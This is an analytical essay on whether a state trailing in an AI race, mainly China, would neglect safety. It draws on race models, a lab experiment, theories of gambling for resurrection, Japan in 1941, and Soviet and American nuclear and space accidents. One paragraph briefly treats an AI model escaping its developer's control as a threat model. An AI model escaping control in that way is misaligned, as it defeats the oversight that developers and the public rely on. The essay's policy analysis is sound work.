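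Zilan Qian couldn't get an answer in Washington to the question of how far ahead is far enough. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead is large enough for full safety when it equals the enmity between the teams. The required lead therefore grows as the competitors become more hostile, which fits Qian's view that it depends on how threatened people feel. Anything that makes losing less harmful would shrink the required lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows this for companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. They have less to lose by coming second, so the winner can take more safety precautions at the same lead. Governments would find it harder to make such a promise about military power.

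### Does a trailing state's haste endanger anyone?

A follower can race as fast as possible without adding any danger if disasters come only from the most capable systems. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make that assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that choose how fast their capabilities grow, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research.

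In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races. The leader advances to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or the follower catches up. A wider gap allows a longer pause, which is the benefit Dario Amodei expects from an American lead. But if the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits, the leader has no incentive to pause, so both firms race and a bigger lead adds no safety. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for profit-maximizing firms, although they think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

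Their assumption fits accidents that only a new capability makes possible. If a model can't escape its developer's control until it reaches some level of skill, the first company to reach that level faces the danger first. The assumption fits misuse less well, because a model six months behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and may be easier to misuse than a stronger model with better safeguards. In that case, a trailing state's carelessness would matter from the start, as it does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

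### An experiment on falling behind

Models of this kind assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people do. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

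The player who had progressed further by the end of the race won 100 units of the game's currency, while a single round paid at most 2.4. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data did not support either of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. The first was that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that a player's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

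These null results prompted exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the claim in the paper's title comes from those analyses. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, after adjusting for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the increase was about 27% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

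Even the direction of the effect depends on the specification. In simpler versions that don't separate cases by what the players had just done, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, although neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so people who prefer it tend to be in front. That makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the habits that produced it, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as causal.

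The opponent's last move had a stronger effect than the player's position. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player who had last chosen Safe had 80 to 90% higher odds of switching to Unsafe, and this estimate was significant with or without the adjustment for the first round. In the preregistered type of statistical model, both effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.057 for the opponent's move and p = 0.064 for position). If governments behave like these players, a trailing state's caution depends less on the gap than on how careful the leader appears to be. The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 would then encourage China to take risks, however far behind it was.

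The experiment also made the risk private, and a setback could hit only a player who won or tied. Someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher payments without any risk. Some of the extra Unsafe play by people who were behind may therefore be a sensible response to the rules of this game. A state that expects to lose an AI race would still be exposed to a disaster that harms everyone.

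Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developed the theoretical model behind the experiment and found that the model's results hold when players share the damage. But the model tracks which strategies spread through a population. Its players can copy a rival's last move but can't react to being behind, so it doesn't show whether shared risk would make a trailing player more careful.

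It does show that the length of the race matters. When the prize is near, players who ignore safety come to dominate unless the risk of a setback is very high. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off staying safe once that risk exceeds 33%, but safe strategies spread only when it exceeds 78%. When the prize is far off, players have more to gain from each round than from finishing first, and safe strategies do better. A government that expects decisive AI within two years may therefore take risks when trailing by a gap that wouldn't worry a government expecting it in twenty.

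### Weightlifters and role-players

Fernández Domingos and Han note that in other laboratory contests, people often take bigger risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize. In a 2012 article, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied a setting with higher stakes, professional weightlifting competitions. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so the researchers could measure risk-taking separately from performance. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far down the ranking took less.

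This is the same hump as in the worked example, found among experienced people competing for large rewards. It is the best evidence here that risk-taking doesn't keep growing as a competitor falls further behind. But an overambitious lift harms only the lifter's own result, so weightlifters don't have to weigh winning against a disaster that would also hit their competitors.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances, is closer to the subject. In 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew lessons from 43 games that facilitators had run over four years. They describe AI races as destabilizing and international agreements as recurring but often fragile. However, the evidence comes from facilitators' observations of many different games, and nobody varied the gap between players while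 keeping everything else the same. It therefore supports a link between racing and instability better than any claim about how states behave at a given distance behind the leader.

### What a firm months behind can say about a state

Google, xAI and Meta were never so far behind that they had to give up. Each had money, chips and skilled researchers, and could reasonably hope that its next release would put it back among the leaders. They therefore belong in the first two rows of the table in the worked example, and their record provides no evidence about the third. Using that record to predict what a country would do if it fell much further behind means extrapolating beyond the data, to a range where the incentive to take risks may fall as the gap grows.

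China's lag in capability, about six or seven months, is similar to one a company could have, but it has a different cause. China has only about a seventh of the American computing power, and a lab can't get chips by skipping safety tests. By the earlier rule of thumb that four times the compute is worth about six and a half months, a month saved on testing would be worth roughly as much as 24% more compute, while the United States has about 600% more than China. The lab would also save that month only once per release. A Chinese lab that neglected testing would therefore probably improve its position less than a trailing American company could, which weakens its incentive to do so.

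Having less compute could make AI development more or less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe when it arrives, depending on the size of the market. Export controls take resources from only one side, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

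A state that has given up on hasty releases may still be dangerous, because it has other ways to improve its chances of winning. Suppose that sabotaging the leader's data centers would raise a distant state's chance of winning from zero to 25%, at a 20% risk of disaster. With the payoffs used earlier, sabotage would be worth trying once E exceeded 4.5, while hasty development wouldn't be worthwhile until E exceeded 6.0. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why the risk from China might not fall even if Chinese labs cut fewer corners.

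A company's caution also reveals little about a state for which losing would be worse. In the middle row of the table, rushing becomes the better choice when E exceeds 0.93. A company with E = 0.5 would stay careful, while a state with E = 2 and the same odds would rush. Meta's decision to delay its assistant in 2026 and xAI's missing system card are therefore both weak evidence of whether governments would act safely.

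Governments also respond to the gap they believe exists. Trager and his coauthors note that a competitor who overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk for both. If the United States overestimates China, it may hurry more than its real lead requires. Chinese leaders could also overestimate or underestimate the gap.

If stricter controls widened the gap, China could fall too far behind for risk-taking to be worthwhile, or it could go from near parity to a gap where risk-taking is worthwhile. Estimates of the lag in months can't show which would happen, because they don't measure how much haste would improve China's chances. The companies' record is a reasonable guide to how a state would act only if haste would help the state about as much as it helped the companies, and if losing would be about as bad for it. China's shortage of chips could limit how much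 haste would help, which is a reason to expect less corner-cutting than the companies' record suggests.

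## What a state can lose when it cannot go bankrupt

Owners of a company close to bankruptcy have a reason to gamble because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Creditors or other people bear any loss beyond that.

Suppose a firm owes 90. A safe plan would leave it worth 80, all of which would go to the creditors. The firm could instead take a gamble that has a 20% chance of making it worth 150 and otherwise leaves it worth 20. The gamble's expected value is only 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 20 = 46. But the owners keep whatever remains after the debt is paid, which is 60 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails. The gamble is therefore worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 to them on average, while the safe plan is worth nothing, so they gamble. The creditors' expected repayment falls from 80 to 34. An actor that bore every loss itself would choose the safe plan.

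Owners can prefer the gamble even when the firm is solvent. If it owed 70, the safe plan would leave them 10 and the gamble would give them an expected 16. They prefer the safe plan only when the debt is below 62.5.

A state has no shareholders who can walk away from its debts, so this mechanism can't operate in it directly. But near-insolvency explains very little of what the American companies did. Of the three, only xAI was a plausible case, and it was unlikely to be desperate for cash when it released Grok 4 without a system card, because it had raised $10 billion in debt and equity about a week earlier. Someone who gives insolvency a 5% chance of being the cause should cap the chance that the companies' behavior transfers to a state at 95%, which barely limits the estimate.

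Limited liability can lead even a rich company to take a risk that a state would refuse. Suppose a company worth $1,000 billion can gain $15 billion from a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 billion of damage. The owners can't lose more than the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion and the shortcut pays. The total expected damage is $100 billion. A government whose own citizens would suffer a quarter of that damage would expect to lose $25 billion and would refuse. If only a tenth of the damage fell on its citizens, it would accept, because foreigners would bear the rest, as creditors do when a company goes bankrupt. So a state should be more careful than a company about disasters at home, but not necessarily about disasters abroad. Bard's bad advice could never have cost Google anything near its total value, though, so this cap on losses doesn't explain that lapse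 either.

### States as firms in a market

The best-known comparison of states to firms is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Nobody directs the firms in a market. Each tries to stay in business, and competition rewards those that copy successful methods and ruins many of the others. Waltz argued that states are in a similar position. John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* reduces the theory to two assumptions: that states are the main actors in a system with no authority above them, and that their primary motive is survival.

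Waltz himself didn't think the comparison between states and firms held completely. If it did, a state that fell behind would face elimination, and the record of trailing firms would be a good guide to how desperate it would be. He noted that few states die while many firms do, and said he would bet on a list of states to outlast a list of companies that included Ford and IBM. The Soviet Union, which was on his list of states, dissolved 12 years later, while Ford and IBM are still in business.

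The Soviet Union was unusual among states that have disappeared because nobody conquered it. Half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, according to political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death*, but disappearances have been rare since 1945. Her earlier statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), found that violent state death, meaning conquest and occupation, virtually stops after that year. The states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals that each fear the other will take the buffer. The study also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This weakens the analogy, because a trailing firm fears ruin on the assumption that weak competitors disappear.

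Fazal has since become less confident that conquest will stay rare. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), she argues that the norm against taking territory is crumbling, and that other powers may be tempted to take some themselves if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine. China is still an unlikely target because it has nuclear weapons and 1.4 billion people, and it isn't a buffer between two stronger rivals.

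Only a very powerful AI could plausibly change that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defense good enough to stop every missile. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. If China's government shared the worry, it would have a reason to fear state death that it otherwise lacks.

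Because states rarely die, they have less cause for desperation than firms, but a reckless government may also last longer than reckless managers at a firm. Markets eventually remove firms that gamble badly, while almost nothing removes a reckless state. Waltz allowed that states often behave foolishly, and Mearsheimer argues that this makes the world more competitive than Waltz's theory describes.

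### When the leader has limited liability

A state can easily survive a failure that ends its leader's career. A leader who expects to lose power therefore chooses a risky policy, because only an unlikely success can save him. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyzed it as a problem of control. A head of state usually knows much more about a foreign conflict than the people he is supposed to serve. They can't easily judge whether his decisions are sensible, but they can remove him if the result is bad. The threat of removal discourages him from starting a foolish war, but it also encourages him to continue a war he is losing, because he will lose office whether the defeat is small or enormous.

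The numbers from the firm example can also describe a state. Suppose the public removes any leader whose policy yields less than 90. The safe policy yields 80, so a leader who follows it loses office. The gamble gives him a 20% chance of staying in power, and if he cares only about that, he takes it. The country's expected result then falls from 80 to 46. The leader is in the position of the firm's owners, and the citizens are in the position of its creditors.

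This happens only if the leader expects to lose office under the safe policy. How badly he expects to suffer afterwards may also matter. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of strongly repressive regimes can survive a modest defeat, so they can settle for one. Leaders of partly repressive regimes have the strongest reason to fight on, because even a modest defeat may lead to exile, prison or death.

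By that reasoning, China's leader, Xi Jinping, should be able to tolerate a lag of six or seven months. It is hard to imagine anyone removing him because a Chinese model scored a few points below an American one. A lag in AI would threaten his position only if it caused something more visible, such as a military humiliation or a long economic slump. Even then, the gamble most likely to save him might have nothing to do with AI, because any benefit from skipping safety tests on a model would come slowly and be hard for others to see.

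### Expecting to decline

A government that believes its safe option is getting worse may gamble, even if its leader is secure and the government would bear every loss itself.

Dale Copeland develops this idea in two books. *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars tend to be started by powerful states that expect a deep decline and would rather fight now than later. Rendall and colleagues draw on it when they say that states have resorted to preventive war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. *Economic Interdependence and War* applies similar reasoning to trade. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, Copeland wanted to reconcile liberals, who expect trade to promote peace, with realists, who think dependence on trade can cause war. He thinks each can be right, depending on what a state expects of future trade and investment. A state that depends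 on trade has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to act while it still can if it expects its rivals to cut it off.

Suppose a state that bears all its losses faces the same gamble, worth 46. Peace will be worth 80 to it if trade continues and 30 if its rivals cut off trade. If p is the chance that trade continues, the expected value of peace is 30 + 50p, which is less than 46 when p is under 0.32. Today's volume of trade isn't part of this calculation, so two states that trade the same amount this year could make opposite choices if one of them expects an embargo.

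This is a closer parallel to the trailing firm's situation than bankruptcy is. A missed target seems to have set off Google's code red, and in both cases the actor responds to a worsening position rather than to insolvency. But Copeland's first argument is mainly about a strong state that fears losing its position, and in AI that describes the United States at least as well as China. It covers China only if Chinese leaders think American AI will stop or reverse their country's rise. His theory is also about war and coercion, so it is a poor guide to how a trailing state's labs would test their models.

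### Japan in 1941

Writers who warn that chip controls could push China into a war are usually thinking of prewar Japan. Japan had very little oil and bought most of what it used from the United States, which its leaders knew was dangerous. Self-reliance was Japan's main foreign policy priority, according to ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, in which Michael Barnhart, a historian of Japan's search for economic security before the war, discusses the problem.

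CNAS's *The Great Decoupling* begins with a 1935 cable in which Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned Washington that Japan needed "economic elbow-room" and would otherwise have to carve out an economic empire by force. Washington didn't take his advice. Japan invaded much of China from 1937, and the United States gradually restricted what it would sell to Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US government froze Japan's assets, and oil sales stopped. Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies joined in.

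Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years, and less if it fought. It could give up most of its conquests in China, as Washington wanted, wait while its reserves ran down, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet that might interfere. Japanese leaders chose to attack in December, even though they knew that American industry was many times larger than their own and that a long war would probably go badly.

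This fits Copeland's argument closely, since each month of waiting left Japan with less oil and a weaker navy relative to America's. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with the historian who wrote *The Economic Weapon*, a book on sanctions, calls this sense of time running out "temporal claustrophobia". Gambling for resurrection may have contributed too, because army leaders had staked their standing on the war in China and couldn't easily abandon it. The two causes are hard to separate because the government's leaders thought the army's position and the nation's were the same.

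Historians also disagree about how deliberate the embargo was. Lehmann (2009) argues that it was deliberate, the result of an American policy that had kept Japan dependent on American oil since just after the First World War. Others argue that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and that officials turned the freeze into a complete ban. ChinaTalk describes bureaucracies fighting over how to carry out the sanctions. If officials did go further than the president intended, a foreign government could easily see more intent in such measures than there was.

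In several ways, the comparison with chip controls breaks down:

- A navy burns its oil, but a chip goes on calculating for years. If all chip sales to China stopped tomorrow, its data centers would keep running and would fall behind gradually, so China has no equivalent of the date on which Japan's tanks would be empty.
- China can make chips, though worse ones and too few. Japan couldn't make oil in useful quantities.
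- The oil embargo threatened Japan's whole economy and its armed forces at once. Chip controls restrict one input, while China continues to trade in almost everything else. 19FortyFive, which thinks Japan's desperation could have a Chinese parallel, concedes that China is richer, more integrated into world markets and much larger as a home market.
- Japan could hope to capture oilfields and pump from them. An army that captured Taiwan's chip factories would find it very hard to run them without foreign machines, parts and engineers.
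- China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which make an attack far more dangerous for the attacker and also make it safer for a weaker state to wait.

Taiwan is also where the comparison is most worrying. Rendall and colleagues note that the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Even if China couldn't use the factories, it could deprive the United States of them. That would make sense for a government that mainly wanted to stop its rival from pulling further ahead, which is a different aim from Japan's in 1941.

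Japan is only one case, and people remember it because it ended in war. The United States also restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until the end of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union never went to war over the restrictions. So a technology embargo doesn't make war likely by itself. Japan's case suggests that the danger is greatest when the trailing state needs something it can't replace, will run out of it by a known date, and believes it could get more by force. China doesn't fully meet any of these conditions at present.

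### Does Beijing think it is losing something vital?

In both Copeland's argument and gambling for resurrection, risk-taking depends on what leaders believe they will lose. A China that sees American AI as a threat to its survival would behave differently from one that sees it as a better product. Perceived losses also affect risk-taking in race models, where enmity between competitors can matter more than the gap between them.

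Most of the public evidence suggests that Beijing sees AI as a useful product. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the debate in Washington sometimes treats AI as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the debate in Beijing is less abstract and focuses on economic and industrial uses. Chinese leaders' goal for 2030 is a $100 billion AI industry that adds over $1 trillion of value in other industries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the government's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which countries could adopt late and still benefit from.

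Official documents are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, and the Transformer article's author has a thesis to defend, since she also co-wrote a paper on how the tech industry uses the race story. How Beijing uses its chips is better evidence. Transformer says that the government has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would need. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network that pools resources across public and private data centers, but this doesn't contradict Transformer, because sharing capacity among many users is very different from giving one project most of the country's best chips.

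Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, infers China's beliefs from its strategy. On his account, China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, he says, it will accept models one or two years behind the American ones and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He argues that a government that believed in superintelligence could not be so relaxed about trailing, because two years would be an enormous gap if American systems had begun to improve themselves.

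The inference is weaker than it looks, because a country that can't get enough chips has to accept a lag whatever it believes, and "fast following" may be its best available strategy. Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence, because Beijing had a choice, and a state as desperate for chips as Japan was for oil in 1941 would have bought them.

Another reading of that decision is that Beijing expects the United States to cut off supplies again, which would be a good reason to avoid depending on them, however important it thinks AI is. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to RAND. That sounds like the pessimism about future trade that Copeland considers dangerous. But Japan's search for self-reliance led to conquest because the oil it needed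 was in other people's territory. China can pursue self-reliance with subsidies and engineers at home, and so far it has. The decision also suggests that Beijing thinks it has time, because giving up good chips now for better domestic ones later makes little sense if the contest will be over in two years.

Some evidence supports the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges, although their companies spend a fraction of what American labs do. RAND says that Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the military as well as the economy. A secret program wouldn't appear in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does "in public", but they note the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The ambitions of company heads are weaker evidence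 in China than they would be in the United States, because the Chinese government has more power to decide whether a private ambition becomes a national one.

Beijing probably thinks that AI is very important and that being several months behind is tolerable. If so, none of the pressures on a state that resemble near-insolvency is strong now, and the American companies' record probably overstates how much risk such pressures will lead China to take. Beijing's view could change faster than the gap does. People in American politics often said that AI would decide who dominates the world, and Chinese leaders can read those claims. Rendall and colleagues think that China could feel compelled to race if that view becomes widely accepted. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published a plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance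 in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

If the Chinese government changed its mind, outsiders could probably tell. It would stop discouraging purchases of American chips and try to get as many as it could. It would also move computing power from factories and apps to one or two labs, which would publish less.

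## Security bureaucracies in place of markets

A Chinese lab that published less and worked mainly for the state would lose some of the outsiders who can now catch its mistakes. When a company sells an AI model, many outsiders can expose or punish its mistakes without its permission. Customers can leave, and people whom the model harms can sue, after which their lawyers can demand internal documents. Insurers can raise their prices or refuse cover, and reporters can talk to unhappy staff, as Bloomberg did at Google after Bard's release.

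A secret government program has no customers to lose, and courts, insurers and reporters seldom learn enough about it to act. Its managers compete with other agencies for money and influence, and they answer to superiors who want results by a deadline. These superiors can punish carelessness far more harshly than any market can, but they notice a missed deadline more easily than a skipped test.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety test would delay a project, and that the delay would harm the country by 10 units and the career of the official in charge by 10. Skipping the test brings a 2% chance of an accident that would harm the country by 1,000 but the official by only 100. The country's expected loss from skipping it is 20, which is worse than the delay, but the official's is only 2, so he skips the test. If he also has an even chance of hiding an accident, his expected loss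 falls to 1. A company manager can face the same temptation, but has less chance of hiding an accident.

### How a government comes to take a risk

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The most familiar is the rational-actor model, which treats a government as a single person who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each option and chooses the best one. Most race models rest on the same assumption, and so does the question of what "China" would do with fewer chips.

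Allison's organizational model treats a government as a group of large organizations that each do what they have practiced. Leaders can choose among existing routines but can rarely get a new one at short notice. Allison used the model to explain an odd Soviet blunder in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles there in great secrecy, but its crews built the launch sites in the open, in the layout they used at home, and American analysts recognized them from the air. A sensible strategist would not have hidden the shipments and left the sites visible, but different organizations did the two jobs, each in its usual way.

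Allison's bureaucratic model explains a decision as the result of bargaining between officials, whose opinions depend partly on their jobs. A navy chief, for example, tends to favor options that use ships. The outcome may be one that none of the officials wanted.

These models predict different behavior from a trailing state. In the rational-actor model, the state takes a risk only if doing so improves its position enough. In the organizational model, a lag by itself changes little, and problems start when leaders set a deadline that staff can't meet while following careful routines. In the bureaucratic model, a lag strengthens the officials who already wanted to go faster.

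The organizational model also gives a reason to expect states to behave somewhat like companies. Allison drew heavily on research on companies, including Cyert and March's account of how a firm starts looking for something new after it misses a target. If that explains Google's code red, a ministry could respond to a missed target in the same way.

Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that Allison had assigned leaders too little responsibility, since a president chooses the officials who bargain and can overrule them. The objection has even more force in China, where Xi Jinping has removed generals and ministers at will. But a leader can overrule only what he hears about, and subordinates who fear him have good reason to hide bad news.

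### Do high stakes make states careful?

Kenneth Waltz, who compared states to firms in a market, argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has long argued the opposite. Their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* presents both positions.

Waltz argues that even a foolish or badly informed government will not attack a nuclear state, because it could lose its own cities in retaliation. He adds that a new nuclear state has few weapons and strong reason to guard them well.

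Sagan argues that military organizations control the weapons, and that their interests and habits differ from the country's. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* describes two of his worries. Officers tend to find preventive war attractive, and may want to destroy a rival's nuclear plants before it is too late. Armed forces left to themselves may also fail to build weapons that could survive a first strike, which makes an enemy attack more tempting in a crisis. Accidents and unauthorized use are also a concern because new nuclear states lack adequate controls over their weapons.

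Even experienced organizations have come close to disaster. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes how, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air-defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the launch signal instead, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

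Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This asymmetry is a good reason for governments to take Sagan seriously, but it helps less in predicting what a state will usually do, because a single catastrophe in 80 years would prove Sagan right even if Waltz had been right on every other day.

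The two positions are also more compatible than they look. Waltz's argument is about hostile action against an enemy who can retaliate. A government that poisons its own workers faces no retaliation, so the same state could act carefully in a crisis while neglecting safety in its factories. The history of Soviet catch-up programs fits that combination quite well.

### Plutonium and hydrogen bombs

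The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, now called Mayak, when it was about four years behind the United States in nuclear weapons. Stalin's government decreed in 1946 that a bomb should be ready by the start of 1948, and the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, ran the project. Even with a copied American design, the bomb was not ready until August 1949.

Mayak didn't build adequate storage for its most radioactive waste. From 1949 to 1956 it poured about 76 million cubic meters of liquid waste, containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. About 124,000 people lived downstream. The authorities eventually moved around 7,500 of them, mostly without telling them why.

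A shortage of uranium made the plant more dangerous. In early 1949 the metal tubes that held the first reactor's fuel were corroding and needed replacing. The Soviet Union had too little uranium for a second load, so workers pulled out the irradiated fuel and sorted it for reuse, which gave many of them large doses of radiation. This is the clearest case in the Soviet record of a danger caused directly by trailing, because a country with plenty of uranium could have discarded the fuel. An AI lab short of chips faces a somewhat different choice because it can train a smaller model, although it might also cut back on tests that need compute.

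In 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity, a tenth of which drifted beyond the site, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people. The Soviet Union had acquired the bomb eight years earlier. The hurry to catch up can explain how Mayak acquired its habits, but the plant kept them long after the original deadline had passed.

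The United States, the leader, stored the most dangerous waste from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, in tanks instead of pouring it into a river, although many of the tanks later leaked. But Hanford also released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it between 1944 and 1947, when no other country had a bomb. In December 1949 it deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies more, in an experiment the Air Force wanted as practice for detecting Soviet plants. The government kept this secret until 1986. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the Techa, because radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, while some of the waste in the river remains dangerous for decades.

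The United States had its largest nuclear test accident while it led in hydrogen bombs by about three years. On 1 March 1954, a device called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had misjudged how one of its ingredients would react. Commanders had gone ahead with the test even though the winds were becoming less favorable. Fallout reached about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

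The Soviet Union took more care when it tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, halving the yield as a precaution. The shock wave still killed a soldier and a small girl, but in this case the trailing state gave up some performance for safety at the same stage of development.

### Rockets and spacecraft

In October 1960 the Soviet Union trailed the United States in deployed long-range missiles. The United States had begun to deploy its Atlas, while the Soviet Union had only a few launch pads for its bulky R-7. Nikita Khrushchev wanted a better missile, the R-16, and the program's leaders hoped to launch it before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November.

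Technicians found faults after they had loaded the R-16 with fuel. Draining it would have meant a long delay, so they repaired it on the pad with the fuel still aboard. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, sat near the rocket to hurry the work. A stray signal started the second-stage engine. Nedelin was among the dead, and counts of the total range from fewer than 80 to 126. The government did not admit what had happened until 1989.

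Americans also worked around fueled missiles. In 1965 a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers who were modifying the site while the fueled missile stood inside. The United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union that year, so it can't have been desperate to catch up.

The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. The Soviet Union was about a year and a half behind the United States in docking spacecraft, and by most accounts party leaders wanted a success around May Day in the revolution's fiftieth year. Engineers had tried to fly three Soyuz craft before Komarov's, all uncrewed. One destroyed itself during its return, one blew up on the pad, and the last came down with a hole in its heat shield.

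Three months earlier, the United States, which led the same race, had lost three astronauts in a fire during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA had filled the Apollo 1 cabin with pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inward. It had used pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft without a fire, and it didn't class the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. Allison's organizational model fits this accident better than any theory about the gap between the countries. NASA did have a deadline, though, because President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

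Both countries stopped crewed flights after these deaths, and both resumed in October 1968. NASA then took the greater risk by sending three men around the Moon that December on a rocket that had never carried a crew and had malfunctioned on its previous flight. It did so partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would get there first. The Soviet Union had a spacecraft that could have carried two men around the Moon. After one lost cabin pressure and crashed on an uncrewed test flight in November, Soviet officials held back, and the Americans got there first.

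The positions had been reversed a few years earlier, and they don't explain much about how the two states acted then either. In 1964 the Soviet Union led in crewed spaceflight, yet it put three men without spacesuits into a capsule meant for one to beat the American two-man flights. The United States trailed in early 1961 but added an uncrewed test after a chimpanzee's flight went higher and faster than planned. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April, and Alan Shepard made his short flight three weeks later.

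### Secrecy without a lag

The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a secret agency can keep building weapons even when it isn't behind. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program, which soon had no real rival.

In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody recorded the removal in the official log, so the next shift started the machinery without one. At least 66 people died, according to a 1994 study in *Science* by Matthew Meselson and colleagues. The government blamed contaminated meat for 13 years, and security officers confiscated hospital records.

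So a state can kill dozens of its own citizens through carelessness without trailing anybody. The case isn't a perfect test, because some people in the program believed that the United States had secretly continued its own work, and they may have felt behind even though they were far ahead. But a forgotten filter is an ordinary maintenance error, and it is hard to see how that belief would have caused it.

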